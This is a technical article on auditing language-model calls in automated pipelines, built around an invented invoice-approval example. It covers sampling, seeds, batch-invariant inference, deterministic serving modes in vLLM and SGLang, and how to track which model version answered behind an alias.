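# How to audit language model calls inside reproducible automation pipelines

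## What a model call changes in a reproducible pipeline

A build pipeline is a chain of automated steps that turns source code into something people can install or run. It fetches the libraries the code needs, compiles everything, runs the tests and packages the result. A data pipeline does similar work on records. Every night it might collect the day's sales from forty shops, clean them, join them to a price list and write a report for the finance department. Nobody watches these pipelines while they run, so when a result looks wrong, someone has to work out afterwards how it was produced.

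Auditing is much easier if the pipeline is reproducible, meaning that identical inputs always give identical outputs. Reproducible Builds, a free-software project, has the strictest version of this idea. Its *Definitions* calls a build reproducible if anyone with the same source code, build environment and instructions can recreate the specified outputs bit by bit. The project's *What's in a build environment?* explains that the environment matters because a new compiler version will probably turn the same source into different bytes. A build is therefore reproducible only with a stated set of tools and versions, and a description of that set should be distributed with the package.

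To make a pipeline reproducible, a team pins its dependencies by naming an exact version of each library, such as 2.4.1, instead of "the latest". It isolates each step so that the step can read only the inputs the team declared, not stray files from the machine or the internet. It also identifies inputs and outputs by content hash, a short fingerprint computed from the data that in practice changes whenever the data changes. GitLab's *Reproducible Builds*, a page in the software company's handbook, requires a fully resolved version number or a cryptographic hash for every item that goes into a build.

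An auditor can check a reproducible pipeline without relying on anyone's word by rerunning it, hashing the result and comparing that hash with the hash of what the organization shipped. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (Hatta, 2026) points out that publishing source code does not protect users from a compromised build server unless somebody can verify that the program came from that source. Several independent rebuilds strengthen the check, because the parties can agree on the correct result and treat any deviating copy as suspect. The Reproducible Builds project gives this as the purpose of its work. A match does not establish that the source was good, since a faithful rebuild reproduces any bugs in it.

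### The invoice pipeline

Later sections also use the following invented example. Every night, a company's pipeline sends 10,000 supplier invoices to a language model hosted by an outside provider. It makes one model call (a request and its response) per invoice, and the model answers "approve" or "hold". Fixed code prepares the input and makes the payments. Each call has about 12 KB of input and 1 KB of output, so a night's traffic is roughly 130 MB.

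Every step in the pipeline except the model call can meet the old standard of reproducibility. The call may return a different answer to the same request, and the model identifier, the name in the request that selects a model, may be an alias that the provider can point at a new version. Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026) writes in *NovaFabric*, which describes an open-source recorder for AI agents, that "'Run it again' is a new experiment, not a reproduction." If the auditor reruns Tuesday's batch on Friday and 1% of the answers, or 100 invoices, come out differently, she can learn little from the mismatch alone, because tampering, a new model and ordinary variation would all look the same.

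So the evidence has to come from what the company kept at the time. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026), which presents a hazard-analysis tool built on language models, acknowledges this. The tool passes its sampling settings to the provider, but the paper doesn't promise identical output and bases its claim of reproducibility on a log with hashes of every prompt and response. An auditor of such a system can't check the output by rerunning the call and has to depend on the quality of the record.

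### Tokens, sampling, temperature and seed

A language model reads and writes tokens, which may be words, parts of words or punctuation marks. To write each token, the model computes a score for every token in a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands, and the serving software picks one and adds it to the text. The model then computes the next scores from that longer text. One different token early in a response can therefore change everything after it.

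The software often converts the scores into probabilities and draws the next token at random according to them, rather than always picking the token with the highest score. Engineers call this sampling. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives the example of a toy customer-service model with four possible next tokens. Their scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0 become probabilities of about 64%, 20%, 14% and 2%. Given the same request, most runs therefore look up the customer's order, but about one in five escalates the case.

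Temperature sharpens or flattens those probabilities. If z_i is the score of token i and T the temperature, the probability is p_i = exp(z_i/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T). In the toy model the top token has 64% at T = 1, 87% at T = 0.5 and 45% at T = 2. T = 0 would mean dividing by zero, so implementations usually take the top token every time instead. That removes the deliberate randomness, but a hosted model's output can still vary because of how servers process requests. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026), which had models carry out the same data analysis ten times, found that results could differ at temperature zero. Some current models do not accept a temperature setting; Claude Opus 5 rejects it, according to *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026).

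The random draws come from a pseudo-random number generator, an algorithm that turns a starting value, the seed, into a fixed sequence of random-looking numbers. Two runs with the same seed, model, request and exact numerical computation will pick the same tokens, even though both sample. But the seed does not control the other three conditions. Hydari and Iqbal note that a seed cannot keep a database row from changing or make a hosted service handle a repeated request under the same hidden conditions.

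### Three properties that share a name

People mean different things when they call such a pipeline "reproducible". "Replay" is also ambiguous. Seyedkazemi Ardebili notes in an earlier paper on the same recorder that some systems use it for sending recorded inputs to a live model, and others for feeding stored responses back in. Three narrower terms help avoid this confusion. A repeatable call returns exactly the same tokens each time the pipeline sends the same request. Playback means running the pipeline again with the recorded responses in place of live calls. Re-execution means sending a recorded request to a live model and comparing the new answer with the old one. For the invoice company, the most important comparison is whether the model still approves the invoices it approved before.

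Playback does not require a deterministic model. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes a runtime that achieves deterministic playback by storing responses, without assuming that the model would repeat them. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) covers debugging systems of several cooperating models. The conditions for its playback guarantee include fixed code and a recording of every response and outside input that affects the run, but not a deterministic model. A pipeline can therefore play back perfectly even if its model never gives the same answer twice. A successful playback is also no evidence of what the model would do today.

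Rerunning a model call often produces the same answer in different text. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, ran five models ten times each at temperature zero with a fixed seed. One task asks whether a set of directions leads back to the starting point. GPT-4o reached the same answer in all ten runs on 99.6% of those questions, but produced the same text on only 46%. On college mathematics, the figures were 50% for the answer and 0% for the text. Those models are old now, but the gap between text and answer remains. In the data-processing workloads of *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026), output strings differed 1% to 7% of the time, while the answers were equivalent more than 99% of the time. A language model judged whether the answers were equivalent, which is reasonable for free text, but a pipeline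 that releases money on a single word should compare the words directly.

A verdict seems less likely to repeat when the case is close. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested a hosted model that returns a verdict and a probability, in five passes on one day. The reported model version was the same for all 2,250 requests, but 2.9% of the items on one test set changed verdict at least once. Every item that changed had an average probability within 0.1 of 0.5. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) sent 50 questions twice to each of five services of this kind. Four made the same choice every time and the fifth did so in 96% of pairs, although only one returned exactly the same probabilities throughout. If invoices behave similarly, re-running the pipeline will give the same verdict on clear invoices but sometimes a different one on borderline invoices, which are presumably the most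 likely to be disputed.

For a single invoice the tests come apart like this:

| Situation | Repeatable call | Playback | Re-execution gives the same verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The wording varies but the verdict does not; the company kept every response | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| The invoice is borderline and the verdict flips between calls; the company kept every response | Fails | Passes | Sometimes fails |
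| The model repeats exactly, but the code reads a live supplier table and nobody kept that night's copy | Passes | Fails if the table has changed | Passes, provided the request itself survives |
| The model repeats exactly until the provider replaces it a month later; the company kept every response | Passes until the replacement | Passes | May fail |

Agents choose and call software tools over several steps, so two runs can reach the same decision through different sequences of tool calls. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) examined repeated runs on synthetic financial tasks. On 50 cases of faulty data, Claude Sonnet 4 reached the same decision in all three runs 84% of the time, but called the same tools in the same order only 26% of the time. In one case, involving a negative trade price, all three runs ended in "quarantine", but only the first also called the tool that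 escalates to a human. In three compliance cases, another model, GPT-OSS 20B, called the same tools in the same order but changed its decision. The invoice pipeline makes one model call per invoice, so it has no sequence of tool calls to compare, which is a good reason to keep it to one call.

The chance that repeated runs all agree also depends on the number of runs, so one matching rerun is weak evidence of reproducibility. Khatchadourian calculates this for a system that returns one label with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1. Three independent runs all agree 73% of the time (0.9³ + 0.1³), and eight runs only about 43%, with no change in the system.

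### The questions an audit must answer

Suppose the company paid an invoice that it should have held. The investigation has to answer the following.

1. What did the pipeline ask the model? This means the exact request, including the instructions and the supplier details that the code added, because the original invoice is only part of it.
2. Which model answered? The main runs in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* requested an alias, jev-latest, and did not log the version that replied. The stability study that did log it came separately, on the same day.
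3. What did the model return? A log that holds only the extracted word "approve" has already lost part of the response.
4. What did the pipeline then do? In Khatchadourian's experiments the code filled in a default label whenever it could not find a valid decision in the response, and the surviving records do not distinguish those defaults from labels the model wrote. An invoice pipeline with the same habit could pay on an answer that the model never gave.
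5. Who had authorized it? Somebody decided that "approve" releases money without a second look, somebody accepted the current version of the instructions, and somebody may have overridden a "hold".
6. What would have changed the outcome?

Records that answer the first five make up the payment's provenance, meaning the inputs, code, model and people that produced it. General-purpose audit rules cover only part of this. FedRAMP's *Audit and Accountability (AU)*, from the US government's programme for approving cloud services, reproduces the federal catalogue of security controls. The catalogue requires an audit record to establish what type of event occurred, when and where it occurred, its source, its outcome and the identities involved. An ordinary server log could meet that requirement for an invoice call without including the request text or the model version. The catalogue is stricter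 about people, with a separate control that requires irrefutable evidence that an individual, or a process acting for one, performed actions such as an approval, but FedRAMP includes that control only in the baseline it labels Class D.

Besides the usual questions, *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) asks whether the action complied with policy and whether the evidence can be trusted. It also proves that if a record lacks a field that a rule depends on, nobody can tell from the record whether the system kept the rule, however many events the record contains. Say the company requires a named employee to accept each new supplier before the first payment. If the log has no field for that employee, an auditor can't use it to determine whether the payment broke the rule, even if it perfectly preserves 10,000 model calls a night.

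Attribution means assigning an outcome to the component or person whose action made the difference. Its core is working out what would have changed the outcome, which is a different sort of question because it concerns a call that nobody made. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) reconstructs the exact state before a chosen step and intervenes there. For the invoice, an investigator might delete a line reading "urgent, already agreed by phone", send the altered request to the same model and see whether "approve" changes to "hold". One changed answer would prove little, because the original request might also get "hold" on another run. The investigator has to send both versions several times and compare how often each ends in "hold".

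## Making a model call repeatable: temperature, seeds and batch effects

A model call can give different results even with the temperature at zero and a fixed seed, because the server's arithmetic can still change a token. Companies can now remove this variation when they run a model on their own machines, and researchers greatly reduced the overhead of doing so during 2026. They usually can't remove it when they buy calls from a provider, and some of the strongest current models no longer accept a temperature setting.

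### What temperature and a seed control

Temperature sharpens or flattens the probabilities, and two other settings shorten the list of candidates for the draw. With top_k, the software keeps only the k most probable tokens, and with top_p, it keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. If k is 1 or p is close to zero, only one candidate remains, which has the same effect as temperature zero and is called greedy decoding.

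Above temperature zero, the seed determines which token the software draws. This is harder to control on a shared server than on a laptop, because all requests may draw from one stream of random numbers, so the number each receives depends on its place in the queue. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training*, from the group behind the open-source serving engine SGLang, describes a sampler that gives each request its own seed. It adds noise to the scores and picks the token with the largest value of z_i/T + g_i, where z_i is the token's score, T is the temperature, and g_i = −ln(−ln u_i) is the noise. The software computes u_i, a number between 0 and 1, from the seed. Over many seeds, the sampler picks each token in proportion to its probability at that temperature.

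In the toy customer-service model, looking up the order had a score of 2.5 and escalating had 1.35. Suppose that at T = 1 a seed adds noise of 0.1 to the first and 1.6 to the second, and the other two tokens' totals stay lower. The totals are 2.6 and 2.95, so the software escalates, and it will do so every time it runs with that seed and those scores. The seed fixes the noise but not the scores. If two totals are almost equal, a change in the last digits of one score can reverse their order. The same can happen in greedy decoding when two scores are nearly tied.

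### Why temperature zero still varies

The problem starts with rounding. A computer stores these numbers with a fixed number of significant digits and rounds after each addition, so the result can depend on the order of addition. With three significant digits, 1000 + 4 is 1004, which rounds to 1000, and adding another 4 gives 1000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives a total of 1008, which rounds to 1010. A language model computes its scores from many long sums of this kind.

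Graphics processors (GPUs), which run most language models, do many additions in parallel, but the operations a model uses to produce text don't depend on which part finishes first. Multiplying the same two matrices a thousand times on a GPU, for example, gives identical bits every time. A server that received exactly the same set of requests again would therefore return exactly the same answers. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by Horace He, rejects the common explanation that answers vary because GPUs add results in the order they finish.

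But the set of requests does change, because a server processes many requests together in a batch to make much better use of the GPU, and requests join and leave the batch between one token and the next. The batch size depends on the server's load, and it affects how the GPU divides up each sum. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four numbers. When the batch holds one request, the software splits the sum between two processors to keep both busy, which gives (a+b)+(c+d). When the batch holds four requests, each processor takes whole requests and adds a+b+c+d from left to right. The two results can differ in their last digits.

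A tiny shift in token probabilities usually doesn't change the output, because the most likely token stays the same. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the exception with a recipe that calls for sugar, flour and one more ingredient. If "eggs" has a probability of 0.500 and "butter" 0.499, a tiny shift can reverse their order, and the model then continues a different text. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) measured how outputs diverge by running 350 requests one at a time and then again under normal load, with 512 tokens per response. The two versions typically matched for hundreds of tokens, and some matched to the end. Once a pair had diverged, most had almost no further stretch of text in common.

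Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to a large open model, Qwen3-235B, at temperature zero. It got 80 different completions, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Most of the variation must have come later, since 992 runs were still identical at that point. An auditor who compares any given run with another picked at random will therefore find an exact match at most about 7.8% of the time.

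A thousand-token response on an open subject can vary in many ways. A 1 KB invoice response is perhaps 250 tokens, and the pipeline acts on only one word of it, the verdict. If the model writes the verdict first, it can change only when the leading candidates for that token are nearly tied. But if the model reasons for two hundred tokens before deciding, a change in any of those tokens may lead to a different verdict.

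In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured how often server load changes a model's final answer. They ran 1,319 school mathematics problems at temperature zero, first eight at a time, then 64, then all at once. With SGLang's standard settings, the text from one Qwen model changed on 790 problems and the answer on 33. For Llama-3.1-70B, the figures were 484 and 16. The Qwen model's accuracy stayed between 93.7% and 94.0% throughout, so a team tracking only accuracy would have missed that about one answer in forty changed. At that rate, a nightly run of 10,000 invoices would include about 250 whose verdict depended on how busy the server was. A choice between two words may well be steadier than a worked calculation, but the company would have to measure that.

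*Reproducible by Seed?* (Conde, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested image generators with a fixed prompt and seed, comparing pictures generated alone with pictures generated in a batch. In the largest run with the model SDXL, repeating a picture alone gave the same pixels for all 100 prompts. Repeating a batch also gave the same pixels for all 16 pictures checked, but all 16 differed from the versions generated alone. Random hardware faults would have made the exact repeats differ too.

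Caching can also affect the output. Servers keep the results of processing a prompt so that they can skip that work when another request begins with the same text. Xin and colleagues point out that a server groups its sums differently when it reads 100 tokens and then writes 50 than when it reads all 150 at once. The invoice pipeline opens every request with the same instructions, so the server may process the first invoice of the night differently from the five-thousandth, even if nobody else is using it.

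### Fixing the order of addition

The remedy is to make the server add numbers in the same order regardless of the batch's size or contents. This gives batch invariance, which means that a request's result does not depend on which other requests the server processes with it. Under the strict definition in *God Does Not Play Dice* (Bao, Wang and Chen, 2026), the output must match bit for bit whatever the size of the batch, the other requests in it and the request's position. The definition assumes the same hardware and software throughout, so batch invariance does not guarantee matching output after an upgrade.

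In practice, an engineer has to rewrite some of the server's kernels, the small programs that a GPU runs for each operation. Thinking Machines Lab identified three operations that add up long lists of numbers, including normalization and matrix multiplication. For normalization, which rescales the numbers inside the model by their typical size, the lab keeps each request's whole sum on one processor core, even if a small batch leaves other cores idle. Matrix multiplication makes up most of the model's work. The lab divides that work the same way at every batch size, which made the operation about 20% slower.

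Attention, the step in which the model weighs earlier tokens to compute the next one, is harder to make repeatable. The list of earlier tokens grows with the text, and one core would take too long to process it all. Ordinary software chooses the number of parts to split the list into based on the GPU's spare capacity, so it might divide 1,000 tokens into four parts of 250. The lab instead fixes the size of a part, so 1,000 tokens always make three parts of 256 and one of 232.

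After these changes, all 1,000 completions of the Feynman prompt were identical, but generation was slower. In a test with a smaller model on one GPU, vLLM, another open-source serving engine, produced 1,000 short responses in 26 seconds with its default settings. The first deterministic version took 55 seconds, and a version with better attention code took 42.

### Cheaper ways to get the same answer

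On a batch-invariant server, every request in the batch runs on the slower kernels, including those that don't need them. Gond and colleagues ran ten ordinary requests on SGLang and got 845 tokens per second. Adding an eleventh ordinary request raised this to 931. When the eleventh request needed a deterministic answer instead, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels, and throughput fell to 415.

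Their own system, LLM-42, generates tokens in the fast, ordinary way and checks them afterwards. Suppose the server has generated three tokens after a confirmed one. It feeds all four back through the model in a single pass of fixed size, which keeps the order of addition the same every time. If the check produces the same three tokens, the server releases them, along with a fourth from the check. If the second token differs, the server keeps the first, takes the check's version of the second, discards the third and resumes from there. In both cases it replaces its stored intermediate results with those from the check, because the fast pass may have left rounding differences that could change later tokens.

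In the eleven-request test, LLM-42 kept throughput at 911 tokens per second. When Gond and colleagues made every request deterministic, the share of tokens the server had to recompute ranged from 0% to 11% across eight workloads with all requests available at the start. The share was higher under live traffic, typically above 6%. Their prototype cannot share cached prompts between requests, which is a real disadvantage for a pipeline that sends the same instructions 10,000 times.

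Newer methods make it practical to have every request be repeatable. CoRun, a system by Zhao and colleagues, processes each prompt separately, then pads the batch with dummy entries while generating output so that the batch size stays constant. This lets it keep most of the fast kernels. One step with 32 requests took 19.4 milliseconds on an ordinary server, 32.6 with CoRun and 88.4 with batch-invariant kernels. *BlockLock* (2026) also keeps the batch shape constant, and reports latency only 0.5% to 0.8% above ordinary batching in PyTorch, a general machine-learning library. That baseline is not a tuned serving engine, so the figure is hard to compare with the others.

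Xin and colleagues observe that many fast kernels are batch-invariant by themselves, and that the batch affects the result only because the server uses its size to choose among them. Detent fixes the few values that determine this choice. Tuned to the expected load, it took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as the engines' standard settings, while the engines' built-in deterministic modes took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long. Xin and colleagues also rebuilt LLM-42 on their own version of SGLang. With live traffic on a small model, LLM-42's median latency was at least 15% higher than Detent's, even when only 2% of LLM-42's requests were deterministic. For long documents processed offline, LLM-42 was slightly faster when at most a fifth of the requests needed determinism.

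An auditor also has to know Detent's tuned values, because two servers with different values may produce different text for the same request. Values tuned for the wrong kind of traffic made one workload take more than four times as long, so operators will have a reason to retune when traffic changes, and each retuning can change answers.

### The deterministic modes in vLLM and SGLang

Most companies will not put a research prototype into their payment process, but they can already switch on vLLM's batch-invariant mode or SGLang's deterministic mode, which both follow Thinking Machines Lab's approach.

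vLLM's batch-invariant mode is still in beta, according to the project's documentation page, *Batch Invariance*. It runs on NVIDIA GPUs with compute capability 8.0 or higher (the A100 generation of 2020 and later), three generations of AMD Instinct GPUs, and Intel GPUs with one particular attention backend (the software that computes attention). The developers have validated models including DeepSeek-V3 and R1, a range of Qwen3 models, Llama 3.1 and 3.2, and OpenAI's open gpt-oss models. Other models may also work. The mode has one known gap, which affects models split across several GPUs (tensor parallelism). If the data that the GPUs combine does not come in multiples of 16 bytes, the server may still change its method with the batch size. None of the validated models has this problem.

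LMSYS introduced SGLang's mode in September 2025 and recommended it mainly for debugging and reproducibility. It had an average slowdown of about 34% on two of its three attention backends. At first it did not cover mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each token, and LMSYS warned that models spread over more than two GPUs needed further work. Xin and colleagues have since run both engines' modes on a mixture-of-experts model across four GPUs, and both passed every test of batch invariance at temperature zero.

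Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested for failures under more conditions. They compared the model's raw scores bit for bit while varying the batch, how the server split long prompts, and the use of cached results. They also compared the scores from generating a response token by token with those from processing the same text in one pass. The table gives the number of matching pairs. FA3 (FlashAttention 3) and Triton are attention backends.

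| Engine and mode | Model | Different batches | Prompt cut differently | Written, then read back | Cached results reused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, default | Llama 3.1 8B | 177 of 296 | 49 of 90 | 53 of 384 | 3 of 14 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant, either backend | Llama 3.1 8B | all | all | all | all |
| SGLang, deterministic, FA3 | Llama 3.1 8B | all | all | all | all |
| SGLang, deterministic, Triton | Llama 3.1 8B | all | all | 3 of 384 | 13 of 14 |
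| vLLM, batch-invariant, FA3 | Gemma 3 4B | 193 of 296 | 0 of 90 | 5 of 384 | 11 of 14 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant, Triton | Gemma 3 4B | 242 of 296 | 0 of 90 | 192 of 384 | 13 of 14 |
| SGLang, deterministic, FA3 | Gemma 3 4B | 206 of 296 | 70 of 90 | 5 of 384 | 10 of 14 |
| SGLang, deterministic, Triton | Gemma 3 4B | 256 of 296 | 70 of 90 | 3 of 384 | 9 of 14 |

A mismatch in the scores may not change a token, and Qin and colleagues do not call every mismatch a bug. Still, an operator who switched on either mode for Gemma 3 would have had no guarantee of repeatable calls, and the responses would not have shown the problem. vLLM's list of validated models includes a Gemma 2 model but no Gemma 3, so it is worth treating only the listed models as validated. Qin and colleagues' engine, Vosti, comes with machine-checked proofs and passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven Llama and Gemma models.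 It generated text faster than vLLM's batch-invariant mode but slower than SGLang's deterministic mode.

Xin and colleagues found that SGLang's deterministic mode repeated seeded responses as long as every request in the batch sampled with a temperature. When one other request in the batch used greedy decoding or top_p, the seeded responses changed in all 20 tests. A company that shares one server between the invoice pipeline and an internal chatbot could have this problem without changing the pipeline.

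New kernels can also bring the problem back. Developers increasingly have AI agents write them, and Bao and colleagues found violations of batch invariance in 19 of the 83 published agent-written kernels where the property applies. Ordinary tests allow small numerical differences, so they don't catch these violations. When Bao and colleagues added explicit checks for batch invariance to three such agents, the share of kernels that passed rose from 67.6% to 91.9%, with a small loss of speed.

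### What commercial interfaces allow

A customer of a hosted model cannot choose the kernels or the batch, only the settings in the request, and providers have been withdrawing those settings. In its guide to moving to Claude Opus 5, Anthropic states that any non-default value of temperature, top_p or top_k returns an error, as it did on Opus 4.7. In its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, for the models it released in November 2026, Anthropic tells developers to omit all three. Customers therefore cannot request greedy decoding on these models. Reasoning is also always on in Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Customers can set its depth but cannot turn it off, and two runs can also diverge at any reasoning token before the verdict.

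During an upgrade, old code that sets the temperature to zero can stop with an error, and the quickest fix is to delete the line. The pipeline then runs again, but it now uses the provider's default sampling instead of greedy decoding. Unless someone records why the line was deleted, an investigator may later mistake the extra variation for a change in the model.

OpenAI once offered more control through a seed setting. *How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter* (2023) introduced this setting along with a response field, system_fingerprint, that identified the model weights and server configuration behind an answer. According to OpenAI, outputs would "mostly be identical" if the seed, the other settings and the fingerprint all matched. But in OpenAI's demonstration, five runs with the same seed, temperature zero and the same fingerprint produced four different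 news items about Mars.

OpenAI has since archived that guide. Its current reference for the chat completions interface, where the sample request names GPT-6.2 Astra, warns that support for settings differs between models, particularly newer reasoning models. In the OpenAI forum thread *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, a developer reports that OpenAI marks the seed as deprecated in that interface. In another thread, *Seed parameter use in 4.1 (and reasoning models too?)*, someone replies that the seed is available only in that interface, which would rule out using it in OpenAI's newer Responses interface. Forum posts are weak evidence of company policy, but nothing in these supports building an audit on the seed. A new design should use the seed or the fingerprint only if the current reference for that exact model lists it. The same rule applies to Google's Gemini models.

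An interface may accept a setting and still give inconsistent answers, so the company should test it. It could send one borderline invoice fifty times and count the verdicts. The test could still miss a rare verdict, because one with a 2% probability on each call has a 36% chance of never appearing in fifty calls.

### How small rates of change add up

If each call repeats its decision 98% of the time and the calls are independent, the probability that a run of 50 calls repeats every decision is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. For the whole run to repeat 95% of the time, each call would have to repeat about 99.9% of the time.

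Real calls vary in stability, and their results can depend on one another. Unequal stability makes a full run less likely to repeat. If 48 of the calls never change and the other two each match half the time, independently, the average is still 98%, but the run repeats only a quarter of the time. Dependence can make a repeat more likely, because if server load happens to be the same in both runs, most of the calls may match together.

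The invoice company's calls do not feed into one another, so the auditor can count the changed verdicts. At a 98% match rate, about 200 of the 10,000 verdicts in a night change. In an agent's run, the first changed decision alters what the model reads next, so the later steps work from different inputs. For an agent, finding the first step where two runs differ is more useful than counting all the differences.

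### Whether determinism is desirable

Joshi and colleagues argue that a language model defines a range of possible answers to each request, and that forcing it to give one answer hides the rest. They distinguish three goals. Bitwise determinism requires identical output every time. Distributional reproducibility requires only that each kind of answer appears as often in one set of runs as in the next. Semantic stability requires that the meaning or the task outcome stays the same. They would prioritize the last two over bitwise determinism. In their experiments, tests that took one greedy answer per question missed failures that appeared when they reworded the prompt, and missed rare harmful answers that appeared only in repeated samples.

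A single greedy answer is a poor basis for judging a model because it hides how likely the other answers were. Suppose a model gives "approve" a probability of 51% on some invoice and "hold" 49%. A deterministic server with greedy decoding will return "approve" every time, so the auditor won't see that the two answers were almost equally likely. Greedy decoding also hides rare errors. A harmful answer with a probability of 1% will probably never appear, while 100 independent samples have a 63% chance of including it at least once.

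The argument is weaker against deterministic servers. Joshi and colleagues say bitwise determinism requires turning off sampling, but vLLM's example of its batch-invariant mode uses a temperature of 0.7 with a fixed seed. A tester can draw 100 answers with 100 recorded seeds, look at the spread and still reproduce any answer exactly. The server removes only the variation caused by load, which has no bearing on whether an invoice is sound.

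Removing the effect of server load helps both testing and audit a lot. Suppose a team edits one line of the instructions and 40 verdicts change. On an ordinary server, the team has to run both versions many times to separate the effect of the edit from the effect of load, but on a deterministic server the edit caused all 40 changes. Some of the 40 may still be near-ties that any small edit would have tipped, so the team should also try a few harmless rewordings for comparison. Auditors benefit even more. Xin and colleagues note that anyone with the same deployment and the same tuned values can rerun a request and check the output bit for bit. This restores the independent check that rebuilding offers in an ordinary pipeline, at least for auditors who can get the same model weights, software and kind of GPU.

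Gond and colleagues take a middle position. They want determinism for evaluations, safety audits and regression tests, but don't require it for creative work. Paying out money clearly belongs in the first group. Detent and similar methods have also reduced the overhead of determinism to a few per cent in some settings, so there is less reason to limit its use.

### Choosing for self-hosted and hosted models

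A company that hosts its own model should use a deterministic mode for any decision it may have to defend, once it has tested that mode on its own model, GPUs and mix of traffic. It has to keep the engine version, GPU type and GPU count fixed, because Zhao and colleagues' guarantee doesn't cover changes to any of these. Greedy decoding suits the nightly run, and seeded sampling suits tests for borderline cases. If volumes are small, the company can also process requests one at a time. At three seconds each, 10,000 invoices would take a little over eight hours. The company still needs to test this setup, because *BlockLock* reports that the default software's output can vary even when the batch contains a single request.

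A company using a hosted model should plan for the same call to return different answers. It can request a fixed model version where the provider offers one, and save every response so that it can replay the run without calling the model again. For large payments, it can also send the request three times and pass any disagreement to a person. If the model answers "approve" 70% of the time on an invoice, the three answers will disagree 63% of the time. If it answers "approve" 99.9% of the time, they will disagree about 0.3% of the time. The extra calls triple the cost for those invoices, but they show which approvals were close, which a single deterministic answer would not.

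Neither arrangement makes the verdict right. Qin and colleagues say that a system can meet their definition of determinism and still produce the wrong output. If a model on a deterministic server approves a fraudulent invoice, it will approve it again on every rerun, and the auditor's perfect match will confirm only that the model gave that answer. Determinism can even help the fraudster because, as Joshi and colleagues point out, it makes an exploit reliable once somebody has found it. A supplier who discovers wording that gets a false invoice approved can send the same invoice to any other company with the same setup and expect the same result.

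## Finding out which model version answered

A company that buys calls from a provider can record the model identifier it sent with each request. This record doesn't establish what answered, because the identifier selects a whole service, most of which the provider can change without changing the name. If the invoice company's verdicts shift between August and September but the logged identifier stays the same, the investigator has to consider every part of the service.

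### What can change behind one name

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, so replacing them replaces the model. The software and hardware that run the weights can change separately. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes running Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, NVIDIA GPUs and Google's TPUs, each with its own optimizations. A provider can also lower the numerical precision, storing each number in fewer bits to save memory, which makes the rounding coarser.

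Other layers sit between the caller and the model. A product may add hidden instructions to each request, and safety filters may stop an answer. The interface fills in defaults for any settings the caller omits, and a router determines which server, or even which model, receives the request.

OpenAI's *Changelog* records that on September 25, 2026, three days after the release of GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed a bug in how both models encoded images. OpenAI kept both names and recommended that customers who send images rerun their evaluations. If the invoice company had been sending scans to GPT-6 Sol, the model might have read the same invoice differently on the 24th and the 26th, even though its identifier hadn't changed.

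Changes in the outer layers can matter as much. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints about its coding tool in spring 2026 to three changes. Engineers lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium on March 4 and reversed this on April 7. On March 26 they introduced a bug that kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning once a session had been idle for an hour. On April 16 they added an instruction limiting text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100. One evaluation later showed that the instruction reduced quality by 3%, and they removed it after four days. Pipelines that called the API directly were unaffected, but one built on the Claude Agent SDK, Anthropic's toolkit for building agents, could have run into all three changes.

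### Fixed identifiers and aliases

A fixed identifier, such as the dated name gpt-5-2025-08-07, is meant to select one version. OpenAI's alias chat-latest instead points to the newest model in ChatGPT. OpenAI changed the underlying snapshot on June 24, August 6, October 7 and November 24, 2026, so a pipeline using the alias would have switched models every six to nine weeks. OpenAI recommends other models for production.

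The name gpt-5.6 is an alias, although it looks like a version. OpenAI routes it to gpt-5.6-sol, one of three models in that family. Google switched the alias gemini-flash-latest to a preview of Gemini 3 Flash in January 2026 and to Gemini 3.5 Flash in May. On its cloud platform, Google promises that such auto-updated aliases always point to the latest stable model, so a customer who chooses one agrees to the changes in advance.

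A company that has to use an alias should record the identifier in the response as well as the one it sent, although the response may only repeat the alias. In *Gemini-flash-latest on Vertex AI*, a post on Google's developer forum, one customer reports that this happened with the model_version field, and that looking the model up returned the version "default". A single test call is enough to check for the same problem. If the response contains only the alias, the investigator has to match the call's timestamp against the provider's release notes. For chat-latest, a call on October 10 clearly went to the October 7 snapshot, but a call on October 7 could have gone to that snapshot or the previous one, because the changelog gives no time of day.

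### Changed defaults and fallback models

Claude's effort setting, which controls the depth of reasoning, defaults to medium on Claude Opus 5.5 and to high on Claude Fable 5.2. If the invoice company switches from Opus 5.5 to Fable 5.2 by editing only the model name, any request that omits the setting will run at high effort instead of medium. Anthropic warns that these requests still succeed and that the change appears only in cost, latency and results. An investigator comparing verdicts from before and after the switch might therefore attribute the effects of both changes to the new model. Setting the effort explicitly before the switch avoids this.

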